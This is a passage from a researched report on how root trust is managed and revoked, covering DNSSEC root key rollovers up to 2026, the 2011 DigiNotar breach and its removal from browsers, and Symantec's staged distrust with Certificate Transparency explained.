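| KSK-2017 | October 27, 2016 | October 2018 to October 2026 | Revocation due January 11, 2027 |
| KSK-2023 | April 27, 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | April 26, 2024 | Since October 11, 2026 | In use |

Dropping KSK-2023 did not harm users, because it had never signed the root zone. But the delay lengthened KSK-2017's service to eight years. ICANN's nominal limit was five, according to *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026). Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, points out that keeping a key longer gives an attacker more time to break it. The HSM maker's product plans set back the replacement by a year, and no keyholder or auditor had any say over them.

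### How resolvers learn to trust a new key

When an ordinary zone such as example.org changes its key, the zone above it vouches for the new one. The root has nothing above it, so the old root key has to sign the new one. An internet standard called RFC 5011 lets resolvers make this change automatically, in four steps:

1. ICANN adds the new key to the root's list of keys, which the current root key signs.
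2. A resolver that sees the new key on a validly signed list starts a timer. It must wait 30 days, or longer if the list's storage period is longer, and see at least two valid lists with the key on them. Then it adds the new key to its trust anchors.
3. ICANN starts signing with the new key. Resolvers still accept both.
4. ICANN marks the old key as revoked, and resolvers stop trusting it.

The wait makes it harder to misuse a stolen key. A thief could sign a list containing their own key, but would have to keep feeding forged lists to the victim's resolver for a month, because under RFC 5011 a single genuine list without the thief's key cancels the timer.

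For KSK-2024, the first step came on January 11, 2025, and resolvers that follow the standard began trusting the key on February 10. ICANN then waited 20 months before signing with it, to give other resolvers time to start trusting it. Automatic updates can fail for reasons as simple as missing file permissions, so Wessels and Arends advise administrators to check that the resolver can write to the directory where it stores its keys.

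ICANN can go back to signing with the old key until the fourth step, when it revokes that key, because resolvers haven't discarded it before then. After the revocation, a resolver that follows RFC 5011 never accepts the key again. ICANN can therefore reverse the 2026 change until January 11, 2027. *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wijayatunga, 2026) presents pausing, extending and temporarily reversing the change as options, and ICANN has signed alternative lists for this purpose since at least February 2025, according to the logs in *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025).

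Revocation doesn't reach every resolver either. In July 2026, about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their trust anchors still listed KSK-2010, seven years after ICANN revoked it. Huston suspects that old software packages keep reinstalling it. Those resolvers would be exposed if anyone still had the private key. Presumably nobody has it, because IANA's list of ceremonies records the deletion of a root key and the destruction of old HSMs at each site in 2019.

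### The first change, a year late

ICANN planned to change the root key for the first time in October 2017. A few months earlier, some resolvers had started using a new feature, RFC 8145, to report to the root servers which trust anchors they held. The reports were confusing. Some resolvers listed keys that had never belonged to the root. Others appeared to have the new key at one time and only the old key at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. ICANN postponed the change for a year.

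The ISP Column (2018) noted that April that the share of reporting resolvers trusting only the old key had at first risen during the extra time, although more of them should have learned the new key the longer ICANN published it. Meanwhile, ICANN and Verisign contacted software developers who had forgotten to add the new key and operators whose resolvers seemed to lack it.

The board voted to go ahead in September 2018, with one abstention and one vote against. *KSK vote was NOT unanimous* (Murphy, 2018) reports that Avri Doria, the director who voted against, objected that no outside, peer-reviewed study of the risks existed. Murphy reported that the change might temporarily cut off a couple of million people.

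ICANN changed the root key on October 11, 2018, with far fewer problems than people had feared. It heard of only two internet providers with outages that the change might have caused. APNIC Labs (2018) thought that count deserved checking against other data. ESNOG's *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS*, a presentation to Spanish network operators, mentions visible problems at a mid-sized provider in Ireland. The postponement had allowed time to fix real faults, but it's hard to say how many users it protected, because ICANN didn't know how many had been at risk.

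### What ICANN could see in 2026

ICANN had much more data by the second change, but it was still unclear how many users would lose service. Wessels and Arends reported in July 2026 that more than 95% of the resolvers sending RFC 8145 reports had adopted KSK-2024. But this figure measures resolvers rather than users, and a resolver may serve anywhere from a single laptop to millions of people. It also leaves out resolvers that don't send reports.

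APNIC Labs tried to count the users whose resolvers trusted a given key. It used another feature, defined in RFC 8509, that makes a resolver answer a specially worded lookup normally if it trusts the key and return an error if it doesn't. APNIC Labs places these lookups in online advertisements, so that users' browsers make them, and records which ones succeed.

In April 2026, Huston found that only 17% of users behind validating resolvers appeared to have one that trusted KSK-2024. On April 20, APNIC Labs added a lookup to sharpen the test. The share fell to 12%, and another 7% appeared to have resolvers that did not trust the key. Huston considered such low adoption improbable and concluded, "We just don't know." He blamed the method, because an error prompts the user's device to try a different resolver, which may not support the test and may return a normal answer.

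Huston estimates that about 35% of internet users are behind validating resolvers. If the 7% figure had been accurate, about one in 40 internet users would have lost service when the new key came into use.

KSK-2024 began signing at 14:00 UTC on October 11, 2026, and ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reports no sign of widespread disruption. Four days later ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, summarized the announcement in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN may never learn of some failures, because a provider whose resolver lacks the new key can turn off validation, which keeps its customers online but leaves them open to forged answers.

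ICANN has no list of who relies on the root key, because anyone can install the public key without asking. This helped DNSSEC spread, but it also means that ICANN has to guess at the effects of each key change. A halt authority would probably see more, because a locked chip has to request every license, but it still couldn't monitor chips that had gone offline.

### If someone steals or loses the root key

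ICANN has never had to replace a root key in an emergency, so its plans for theft and loss remain untested. Even if PTI met its 48-hour target for creating an interim key, getting resolvers to accept that key would take much longer.

After a theft, PTI would still have the stolen key and could use it to introduce a new one. But resolvers that update automatically would wait 30 days before trusting the new key, and the thief could forge signatures in the meantime. PTI could not revoke the stolen key on the first day, because resolvers that trusted no other root key would be left without a working trust anchor. A thief who controlled the data reaching a victim's resolver could also block the revocation.

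Losing the key would be worse for availability. PTI could no longer sign the new key with the old one, so RFC 5011 would not work at all. Operators would need the promised 30 days' notice to install the new anchor themselves or get it through a software update.

The history of KSK-2024 suggests that 30 days would be tight. IANA put the key on its website in July 2024, six months before adding it to the root zone, but only a small share of reporting resolvers picked it up in that time. The share rose sharply in February 2025, when the automatic timers ran out. Operators would surely move faster in an emergency than they did for a change two years away, but many would probably miss the deadline, and some would turn validation off.

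A spare key would help in both cases if resolvers already trusted it. The Register listed a standby key among the ideas IANA had to consider after the problems of 2020. The slow change of keys has in effect provided one temporarily. Since February 2025, most validating resolvers have trusted both KSK-2017 and KSK-2024, so ICANN could revoke one and continue with the other. This backup will end when ICANN revokes KSK-2017 in January 2027, unless it publishes another key first.

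### Changing the algorithm

All the root keys so far have used the RSA signature algorithm. In February 2026 ICANN asked for comments on a proposal to replace it. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes the 12 responses, one of them from ICANN's own Security and Stability Advisory Committee, as ranging from broad support to technical concerns. The next change of root key, planned for 2029, is supposed to replace the key and the algorithm together, according to SIDN's *New KSK-2024 trust anchor published on IANA website*. SIDN runs the Dutch .nl domain and has an engineer on the team studying the change.

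Murphy noted in 2018 that elliptic curve keys, which are smaller, could reduce DNSSEC traffic. Algorithms designed to resist quantum computers have much larger keys and signatures, which is an obstacle to using them. Huston advises keeping DNS replies under 1,210 bytes, since bigger ones may have to travel in fragments. He sees little urgency in protecting most DNSSEC keys against quantum computers, since operators replace them within a year or two, but thinks that an eight-year life for a root key makes the problem much more urgent.

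Changing the root key's algorithm is harder for resolvers than changing only the key, because a resolver with the right trust anchor can still fail if its software cannot check the new kind of signature. RFC 5011 does not update that software. ICANN would have to measure in advance how many resolvers had this problem, using methods that have so far not reliably shown which keys resolvers trust. It would also have to keep to a three-year cycle, as it planned to do after the 2018 key change.

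## How did browser makers cut off DigiNotar?

Each browser relies on a list of certificate authorities, called a root store, rather than a single root key. It accepts a signature from any authority on the list as proof that it has reached the right website. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used one of these authorities, DigiNotar, to make false certificates for Google and dozens of other names. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists soon after the news came out, and within a month the company was bankrupt.

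### Any authority can vouch for any site

To get a certificate, a website's operator sends the site's public key to a certificate authority. The authority is supposed to check that the applicant controls the site's name, and then signs a certificate linking the name to the key. When someone visits the site, the browser follows a chain of signatures from that certificate to one in its root store. It also checks that the site has the matching private key.

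A false certificate contains the attacker's public key in place of the site's, so the attacker can pass both checks. The attacker must also divert the victim's traffic, for example by feeding forged addresses to a resolver, an attack that DNSSEC is meant to prevent.

DNSSEC limits which domains each key can sign for. The operator of .nl, for instance, can't sign data for google.com. Certificate authorities had no such limit in 2011. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said that a browser would accept about 600 authorities and called each one a single point of failure. Even if Google bought its certificates from a careful authority, an attacker could impersonate it with a certificate from a careless one. As ENISA pointed out, this left websites with little incentive to choose a more secure authority.

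### Who keeps the list

Browser and operating system makers decide which certificate authorities their software trusts. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, observed that they decide this independently. If they remove an authority, the effect on their users is much the same as if the authority had revoked every certificate it ever issued.

Governments that want their own roots on the list have to apply. When the Dutch state asked around 2010 what had happened to its application for a second root, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, replied that it added roots in batches, about every three months. Removal can be much faster. During the DigiNotar affair, Mozilla's developers estimated they could release an update in about 24 hours.

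Deleting a company's root from a browser's trusted list doesn't always work, because other authorities may have vouched for the company. Mozilla's developers found that Entrust and CyberTrust had both signed DigiNotar certificates, so a browser could still trace those certificates to a trusted root. Mozilla therefore kept DigiNotar's root and several of its lesser certificates in the software but marked them as distrusted, as described in *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011). A chip that accepted more than one halt authority would have the same weakness if one authority could vouch for another.

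The change then had to reach users. According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat*, Windows Vista and later versions checked Microsoft's list for changes every seven days, but Windows XP had a list that only a security patch could change. People who never installed updates continued to trust DigiNotar.

### The break-in

A group of Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998, and the American company VASCO Data Security bought it in January 2011. DigiNotar sold certificates to websites under its own name and issued others for legally binding electronic signatures. It also supplied certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system, under a root the state owned.

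Most of what is known about the intrusion comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on August 30, 2011. Its chief executive, Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, gave preliminary findings within a week. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, published the full investigation the following August. Together they establish this sequence:

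| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| July 1 | The intruder reaches the network that contains the certificate servers |
| July 10 | After eight days of attempts, the intruder makes the first false certificates, including one for Google's sites |
| July 19 | A routine check reveals certificates that don't match DigiNotar's records, and the company revokes 128 |
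| July 21 | DigiNotar revokes another 129 |
| July 27 | DigiNotar revokes 75 more; an outside security firm reports that the intruder controlled two certificate servers |
| July 28 | DigiNotar finds that someone in Iran has been checking the validity of false certificates |
| August 4 | Large-scale use of the false Google certificate begins in Iran |
| August 28 | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google help forum |
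| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate, and browser makers start to remove DigiNotar |

DigiNotar's staff had to pass interlocking doors and a hand scanner to reach the certificate servers, and an HSM held the private keys. But the HSM was on the network, so that the servers could get certificates signed automatically once an employee had activated a key with a smart card and a PIN. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs that keys had been active during the intrusion, and DigiNotar had almost no records of when anyone had used the cards.

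The intruder did not need to steal a key, because anyone who controlled the servers could get the HSM to sign false certificates. ICANN avoids this danger by keeping its HSMs offline. An office that issued chip licenses automatically would be closer to DigiNotar's position.

Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates, about 200 more than DigiNotar had revoked by the end of July. There may have been others, because the intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers and tampered with records stored on them. The Google certificate used in Iran didn't appear in DigiNotar's records.

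### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar kept the break-in secret. At the end of July, its staff believed they had contained it. Companies that issued PKIoverheid certificates were contractually required to report serious incidents to Logius, the government's digital services agency, but Dirkx found that DigiNotar had concealed this one. It didn't warn Mozilla either, although the intruder had made certificates for Mozilla's browser add-on download site.

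Meanwhile, DigiNotar's own servers were receiving evidence of the attack. A browser can check with an authority whether a certificate has been revoked, and from August 4 DigiNotar received a flood of these queries from Iran, all about one Google certificate. DigiNotar had no record of issuing it, but its server still reported the certificate as good, because the standard of the time made that the normal reply for any certificate not revoked. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to reject every certificate missing from its records.

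Fox-IT later used the queries to estimate the number of victims. They came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the rest appeared to belong to proxies and similar services that hide a user's location. The number of people is uncertain, because people can share an address or use more than one. Whoever intercepted their traffic could have read their email, logged in to their Google accounts and used the email to reset passwords on other services. Several traces led Fox-IT to an intruder in Iran, but it did not publicly identify anyone.

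The attack became public because Chrome had a separate check for Google's own sites. An ordinary browser would accept a google.com certificate from any authority in its root store. Chrome also compared the certificate with information that Google had built into the browser, and the one DigiNotar had issued failed this check. A customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline saw the warning and asked about it in public.

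This was partly luck, because users of other browsers saw no warning and the check covered only Google's sites. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought it plausible that attackers had used other false certificates on a much smaller scale. Browser makers now also rely on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested.

### What the auditors missed

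DigiNotar had passed regular independent audits, the last in March 2011, three months before the break-in. Its website displayed an auditor's statement that the company met the European standards for certificate authorities. Yet Fox-IT found outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. One weak password gave access to every certificate server. Frantzen (2011) noted in *DigiNotar breach* that pages left by earlier hackers, some dating from May 2009, had remained on the company's website until that week.

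The March audit might have found the weak password, though it could not have detected an intruder who arrived in June. Dirkx explains some of the reasons it missed the password. Auditors made a full examination only every three years, looked at selected areas in between, and never came unannounced. Some concentrated on management procedures and others on the technology, and the government paid little attention to the difference. The responsible ministry relied on the auditor, and the telecommunications regulator, OPTA, relied on audit reports but had not yet requested the one from March.

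DigiNotar's record is a reason to be cautious about ICANN's clean audits too, although DigiNotar offered outsiders nothing comparable to ICANN's public ceremonies.

### The Dutch exemption

Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering gave three reasons in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* for removing the company completely. DigiNotar had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla couldn't block only the false certificates because it didn't know about all of them.

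A commenter objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that DigiNotar's innocent customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla engineer, replied that DigiNotar had no right to be included in Mozilla's products and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. That is a reasonable answer to DigiNotar and to Firefox users, but it is less helpful to a Dutch town hall, which doesn't choose its visitors' browsers.

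Mozilla at first exempted the Dutch government's PKIoverheid certificates at the government's request. These certificates depended on the state's root, not DigiNotar's, but Mozilla's patch would have blocked them because DigiNotar had issued them. GovCERT, the government's computer emergency team, told Mozilla that DigiNotar produced them separately and that, in GovCERT's assessment, the intruder had not compromised them. Google also exempted the government certificates at first, according to The Register (2011).

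GovCERT's assessment seems to have depended largely on DigiNotar's word. The Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the crisis, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, records a conference call on August 30 in which DigiNotar told GovCERT that only its own-brand certificates were affected. Mozilla was relying on the Dutch government, and therefore indirectly on DigiNotar, which had just spent six weeks hiding the break-in.

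Some of the people working on Firefox were uncomfortable with the exemption. In *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, a developer who signed as gerv first reported that the patch covered only one of the state's two roots and was blocking legitimate sites. The programmers corrected this. A note in the code said that the exemption was "By request of the Dutch government", and one participant wanted to reword it because it implied that Mozilla had given in to pressure. Another warned that DigiNotar was using the exemption as a revolving door. The developer replied that Mozilla considered the exemption justified and in line with what other browsers were doing.

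On September 2, Fox-IT told DigiNotar and GovCERT that it could not rule out that false government certificates had been issued. Fox-IT had found no proof of any, but the intruder had gained full control of the server that issued government certificates, and two serial numbers there matched no known certificate. That night the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar. Mozilla withdrew the exemption and released the updated Firefox on September 6.

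### A week's delay from Microsoft

The government now had to replace its certificates before browsers stopped accepting them. According to Dirkx, it didn't know how many it had or what they were for, because nobody had kept a list. With VASCO's agreement, it took over DigiNotar's certificate operations. It hoped to arrange an orderly move to other suppliers and to prevent browser makers from distrusting all certificates under the state's root, including those from other companies. A contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker did propose removing the state's entire root, arguing that the government should have revoked DigiNotar's authority itself instead of leaving Mozilla to deal with the company.

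Microsoft had already removed DigiNotar's two roots from its trust list on August 29, which covered all the false certificates it knew about. It planned to block everything else from DigiNotar, including the government certificates, on September 6. The trade publication CIO reported that Donner was mainly worried about automatic communication between computers, which would take longer to fix than websites. Officials expected trouble with tax payments, court documents, population records, benefits and policing.

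Dutch ministers decided on Sunday, September 4, that Microsoft had to postpone the update. According to the inspectorate, the company was torn because it feared losing its users' trust if other companies blocked the certificates first. Microsoft agreed to wait on Monday morning. In *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*, Forstrom (2011) announced that Microsoft would delay the update for a week in the Netherlands only, "at the explicit request of the Dutch government". Dutch users could install it by hand in the meantime. Microsoft backed out of a joint press release because it didn't want to appear to let a government direct its security decisions.

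Because of the delay, most Dutch Windows users would for another week accept government certificates that nobody could vouch for. Windows XP needed the patch to block the known false certificates, so Dutch XP users also remained exposed to those unless they installed it themselves. Fox-IT never found a false government certificate, so the delay seems to have done no harm, but the officials who took the risk could not have known that in advance.

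Public services still suffered. The government could not guarantee the safety of DigiD, the login that citizens use for official websites, until September 6. It told people to go back to pen and paper, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Lawyers had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and the crisis team sent specialists to help struggling municipalities. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) cited a newspaper report that most government sites had nearly shut down. Dirkx concluded that the affair had done no great damage to the continuity of services, and gave some of the credit to luck, since the news came on a Friday and officials had a weekend to prepare.

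The Dutch interior ministry wanted a gradual move away from DigiNotar, but on September 14 OPTA ended the company's registration to issue certificates for legally binding signatures. DigiNotar then had to revoke the ones it had issued, and several affected organizations, including other government bodies, took OPTA to court. By then DigiNotar had little business left. It filed for bankruptcy on September 19, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day. Three weeks earlier, VASCO had said it expected the breach to have a minimal effect on DigiNotar's certificate business.

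### Why it was so fast

Browser makers acted within a day or so of the post from Iran, and Mozilla completed the removal in nine days. But by the time they acted, 50 days had passed since the intruder made the Google certificate, and 41 since DigiNotar first discovered false certificates. Browser makers can distrust an authority only once they know that something is wrong, and DigiNotar's delay used up most of the time in which a quick response would have protected people in Iran.

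DigiNotar was also easy to remove because few people outside the Netherlands would have noticed that its certificates had stopped working. ENISA contrasted it with Comodo, an authority that had about a quarter of the world market and had suffered a similar attack in March 2011. ENISA warned that removing Comodo would have had serious consequences worldwide and that authorities of that size might be too large to fail.

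Browser makers blocked Comodo's false certificates but kept the company on their lists. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately. That may well be true, but Comodo was both more honest and much larger than DigiNotar, so comparing the two can't show which difference kept it on the lists. Some readers of Mozilla's announcement suspected it was size. Symantec would be a better test, because it was as large as Comodo and had lost the browser makers' confidence by 2017. They chose to remove it in stages.

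## Why was Symantec removed slowly, and how are authorities removed now?

Browser makers took 21 months to stop trusting Symantec after the January 2017 discovery that set off the final inquiry. Much of the web depended on the company's certificates, and nobody had found an attacker using them, so Google and Mozilla gave websites time to replace them. Browser makers now have faster and less disruptive methods. They can refuse an authority's new certificates while still accepting its old ones, and block leaked keys within hours.

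### The test certificates of 2015

Symantec, an American security company, ran several of the oldest certificate authorities under brands such as Thawte, GeoTrust and VeriSign. (It had bought Verisign's certificate business, but not the part of Verisign that signs the root zone.) In September 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had created a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Symantec's staff had made it to test their own systems.

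Symantec reported 23 certificates of this kind, covering five organizations. Google engineer Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more within a few minutes using public logs. Symantec looked again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

The practice went back to 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of Symantec's failures and the company's replies. Most of the certificates named unregistered domains and put few people at risk. Industry rules had allowed such certificates for testing until April 2014. The google.com certificate was more serious because Symantec's employees had access to its private key. Symantec fired three people and said that no test certificate had left its network. Mozilla doubted this because some of the certificates were in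 the public logs.

Google was especially concerned that Symantec could not work out the extent of the problem even after an audit. It therefore required Symantec to enter every new certificate in the public logs from June 1, 2016.

### How the public logs work

The logs are part of Certificate Transparency, a system that Google's engineers designed after the DigiNotar attack. Its purpose is to make browsers reject a certificate unless the authority has disclosed it publicly. It works like this:

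1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs, which different organizations run.
2. Each log operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a set period, typically a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the signatures on the timestamps. It rejects the certificate if there are too few from logs that the browser maker accepts.
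5. Site owners, researchers and browser makers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

A log operator could cheat by leaving out a certificate or deleting it later, so the design lets outsiders check. The operator hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. The operator signs this top hash, which would change if anyone altered an entry.

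Suppose a log has eight certificates and a researcher wants proof that it contains the third. The operator supplies three hashes: one for the fourth certificate, one for the first two together, and one for the last four together. The researcher hashes the third certificate, combines the result with the other three hashes in the right order, and should arrive at the signed top hash. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with about a billion entries (2 to the power of 30) needs 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

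Another short proof shows that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's. This makes the log append-only, because anyone who kept yesterday's top hash can detect a deletion. A dishonest operator might still show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else, and people would notice only if they compared top hashes. Requiring timestamps from several operators makes this deception harder.

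Under this system, browsers would have rejected the false Google certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had published it in the logs. But the logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if somebody checks them.

### From 127 certificates to 30,000

Google's logging requirement soon exposed another failure. TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs* reports that in January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the founder of a certificate management company, found 108 improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Some of them were for the domain example.com and dated from July 2016, about six weeks after the requirement took effect, according to Mozilla's record of the case.

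The investigation led to CrossCert, a South Korean company and one of four outside firms that Symantec allowed to issue certificates in its name. The certificates did not show which firm had issued them. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the record of overrides.

Symantec relied on audits to supervise these partners. But CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. Another partner, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016. A later audit found that the firm let poorly trained staff issue certificates and let people without a trusted role use the system. A third firm seems never to have had an audit against the industry's basic rules for website certificates. Mozilla concluded that only luck had prevented CrossCert's failures from happening at the other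 firms.

Between 2009 and July 2016, a signature from Symantec also made browsers trust certificates issued by a United States government system. Mozilla had not accepted the government's application to join its root store, and thought it probably never would. Symantec blamed browsers for ignoring restrictions written into the certificates. After an outsider pointed out the problem in early 2016, another authority, IdenTrust, revoked a similar signature within about a week, while Symantec let its own expire months later.

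By March, Google said its inquiry had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. Symantec replied that the correct number was 127 and that those certificates had harmed no consumers, according to SC Media. CrossCert had issued 127 certificates with confirmed faults. The larger figure appears to cover every certificate the four partners had issued, since Mozilla lists more than 10,000 from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from the others.

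Google overstated the problem if it meant that all 30,000 certificates were faulty, because nobody had shown that. But Symantec's figure was also misleading, because many of the other certificates might have been faulty too. Symantec planned to check them using the other partners' own records, which Mozilla considered suspect given the state of those partners' audits. Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, also struck three accusations from the list because there was no evidence that Symantec had done anything wrong in those cases.

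### Google's first proposal

Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, reproduces the plan that Google published on March 23, 2017. It had three parts:

- Chrome would accept only Symantec certificates with shorter and shorter total lifetimes, starting at 33 months in Chrome 59 and falling to nine months in Chrome 64.
- New Symantec certificates could last no longer than nine months, so that Google could act again within that time if more problems appeared.
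- Chrome would immediately stop giving special status to Symantec's extended validation certificates, for which an authority also checks the legal identity of the site's owner. Symantec could ask for this status back after a year.

Symantec called Google's proposal unexpected and irresponsible, and complained that Google had singled it out when every major authority had made mistakes. It supported shorter certificate lifetimes if they applied to the whole industry, according to iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*. It also offered its own plan for improving its checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Rejects Google’s Certificate Plan, Promises To Be Good From Now On*.

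Symantec's complaint about being singled out is not very convincing, because Google had treated other authorities more harshly. In *Google's past discussions with Symantec*, Sleevi (2017) cited DigiNotar, which Google had cut off permanently. At two meetings that April, Google's staff told Symantec's leaders that a clean audit doesn't prove an organization is secure, since a company can limit what the auditors examine. Google's staff said they cared more about how openly and quickly an authority responds when something goes wrong.

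Jakob Bohm, replying to Sleevi on Mozilla's mailing list, thought removing Symantec's extended validation status was punitive, because none of the known problems seemed to involve extended validation certificates. But one of the problems Mozilla listed was that three of Symantec's partners had issued such certificates without the required audits.

### Why Google didn't cut Symantec off at once

In January 2015, more than 30% of all valid certificates came from Symantec. Its share had fallen by 2017, but Google feared that removing Symantec immediately would still break many websites. Chrome did not record which authorities its users' connections depended on, so Google used data from Firefox, where Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks. Google warned that this figure greatly overstated the likely disruption because it gave extra weight to busy sites, many of which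 replaced their certificates automatically.

Google also worried that users who saw security warnings on many familiar sites might learn to click past them. If only one browser displayed the warnings, users would probably blame the browser, which gave browser makers a reason to act together.

Symantec could be removed because its customers could buy replacement certificates from its competitors without asking its permission, since any trusted authority can vouch for any site. The owner of chip 7 could not switch in this way if the chip accepted only the Office's key.

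Some customers could not switch so easily. Older devices may recognize only a few long-established authorities, and some apps and devices accept only certificates that lead back to a particular Symantec root. To help these customers, Google suggested on April 18, 2017 that other authorities check applicants and issue certificates on their own systems, while Symantec dealt with the customers and vouched for the new issuers with its old root keys. In Bohm's view, this amounted to asking Symantec to become a certificate authority in name only.

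### The final plan

Google settled on its final plan on July 27, 2017. The plan included letting an outside operator issue certificates for Symantec, and Symantec chose DigiCert, a competitor. Symantec then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of rebuilding its own systems, according to Google's public announcement, *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (September 2017).

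Chrome removed trust in three steps, listed in Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*:

| Version | Release | Symantec certificates that Chrome stopped accepting | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 65 | Early 2018 | Those issued from the old systems after December 1, 2017 | DigiCert had taken over, so websites no longer needed new certificates from the old systems |
| Chrome 66 | April 2018 | Those issued before June 1, 2016 | Symantec had not had to log them all, so outsiders could not check them properly |
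| Chrome 70 | October 2018 | All others from the old systems | The same poorly supervised organization had issued them |

The first step affected almost nobody. According to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), a website needed a special agreement with DigiCert to get one of these certificates, which were meant for old devices rather than browsers.

Google chose the date of the second step partly to suit website operators' schedules. It rejected October 2017 as too soon, and December because many companies freeze system changes at the end of the year. Versions due in January and March would have required testing around the holidays. Mozilla had proposed December 1, 2017. Markham noted that Mozilla could still act before Google, but would then be the first to risk breaking websites.

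The last step of the distrust reached a small percentage of Chrome users first, then everyone over several weeks, so that websites could respond to the first complaints. Companies could also keep trusting Symantec certificates on their own computers until January 2019.

Firefox was supposed to follow nearly the same timetable. Firefox 60 began rejecting the oldest certificates in May 2018, which affected fewer than 0.15% of websites, according to SecurityWeek's *Mozilla Reinforces Commitment to Distrust Symantec Certificates*. The final step was due in Firefox 63 that October. But in the summer about 3.5% of the top million websites still used certificates that Firefox would reject, and on October 10 the figure was well over 1%. These sites had received more than a year's notice, and DigiCert was offering free replacements.

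Mozilla then postponed the final step to Firefox 64. In *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018), it acknowledged that waiting carried a security risk, but judged that breaking so many sites would be worse for users. Chrome went ahead that month. Apple had set later deadlines than Mozilla or Chrome, according to DigiCert's *Our Latest Symantec Distrust Guidance*.

Google and Mozilla made exceptions for a few authorities that outside companies ran independently under Symantec's roots. Markham (2017), in *Mozilla's Plan for Symantec Roots*, identified one that belonged to Google and seven that belonged to Apple. Nobody had questioned how these companies ran them, and Mozilla thought a year was too short for them to move. That seems reasonable, but it also let Google, which was leading the removal, keep its own certificates working. Peter Bowen, another participant in the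 discussion, pointed out that other companies also had products that depended on Symantec's roots. DigiCert planned to help those companies by creating new authorities whose certificates the old roots would sign.

### Symantec and DigiNotar compared

| | DigiNotar | Symantec |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Browser makers began removal within about a day of the public report | 21 months from Ayer's discovery to Chrome 70 |
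| Warning to websites | A few days, with an extra week for Dutch users of Windows | Nearly nine months before Chrome 66 and over 14 before Chrome 70 |
| Evidence | A false certificate in use against people in Iran, and an unknown number of others | Faulty certificates in public logs, poor audits and Symantec's own answers |
| Harm to bystanders | Disruption to Dutch courts, local governments and public services | Work for many website owners, and errors on sites that had not switched |

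The long warning greatly reduced the disruption, but it left users relying for many more months on certificates that Google no longer had confidence in. No known attack resulted, though browser makers could not be sure in advance that none would, especially for the older certificates that Symantec had never logged.

Symantec's removal shows that browsers can stop trusting even a very large certificate authority. It doesn't show how much of the delay was due to size, because Symantec, unlike DigiNotar, had no known victims, which may also have slowed its removal.

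### Refusing only new certificates

In more recent cases, Google has usually set a cutoff date and refused only certificates that an authority issues after that date. Websites can keep their existing certificates until they expire and then get new ones from a different authority.

Google announced this treatment for Entrust, a long-established American authority, in June 2024, citing repeated failures to follow the rules and unkept promises to improve. After a short extension, the cutoff was November 11. A few months later, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor.

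The next authorities to be removed were Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telephone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian company. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced on May 30, 2025 that Chrome would stop trusting them by default. Chrome 139 would reject certificates that either company issued after July 31, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*. Websites therefore had two months' notice, and they could gain more time by getting a new certificate from the same company before the cutoff, though Google noted that they would eventually have to change authorities.

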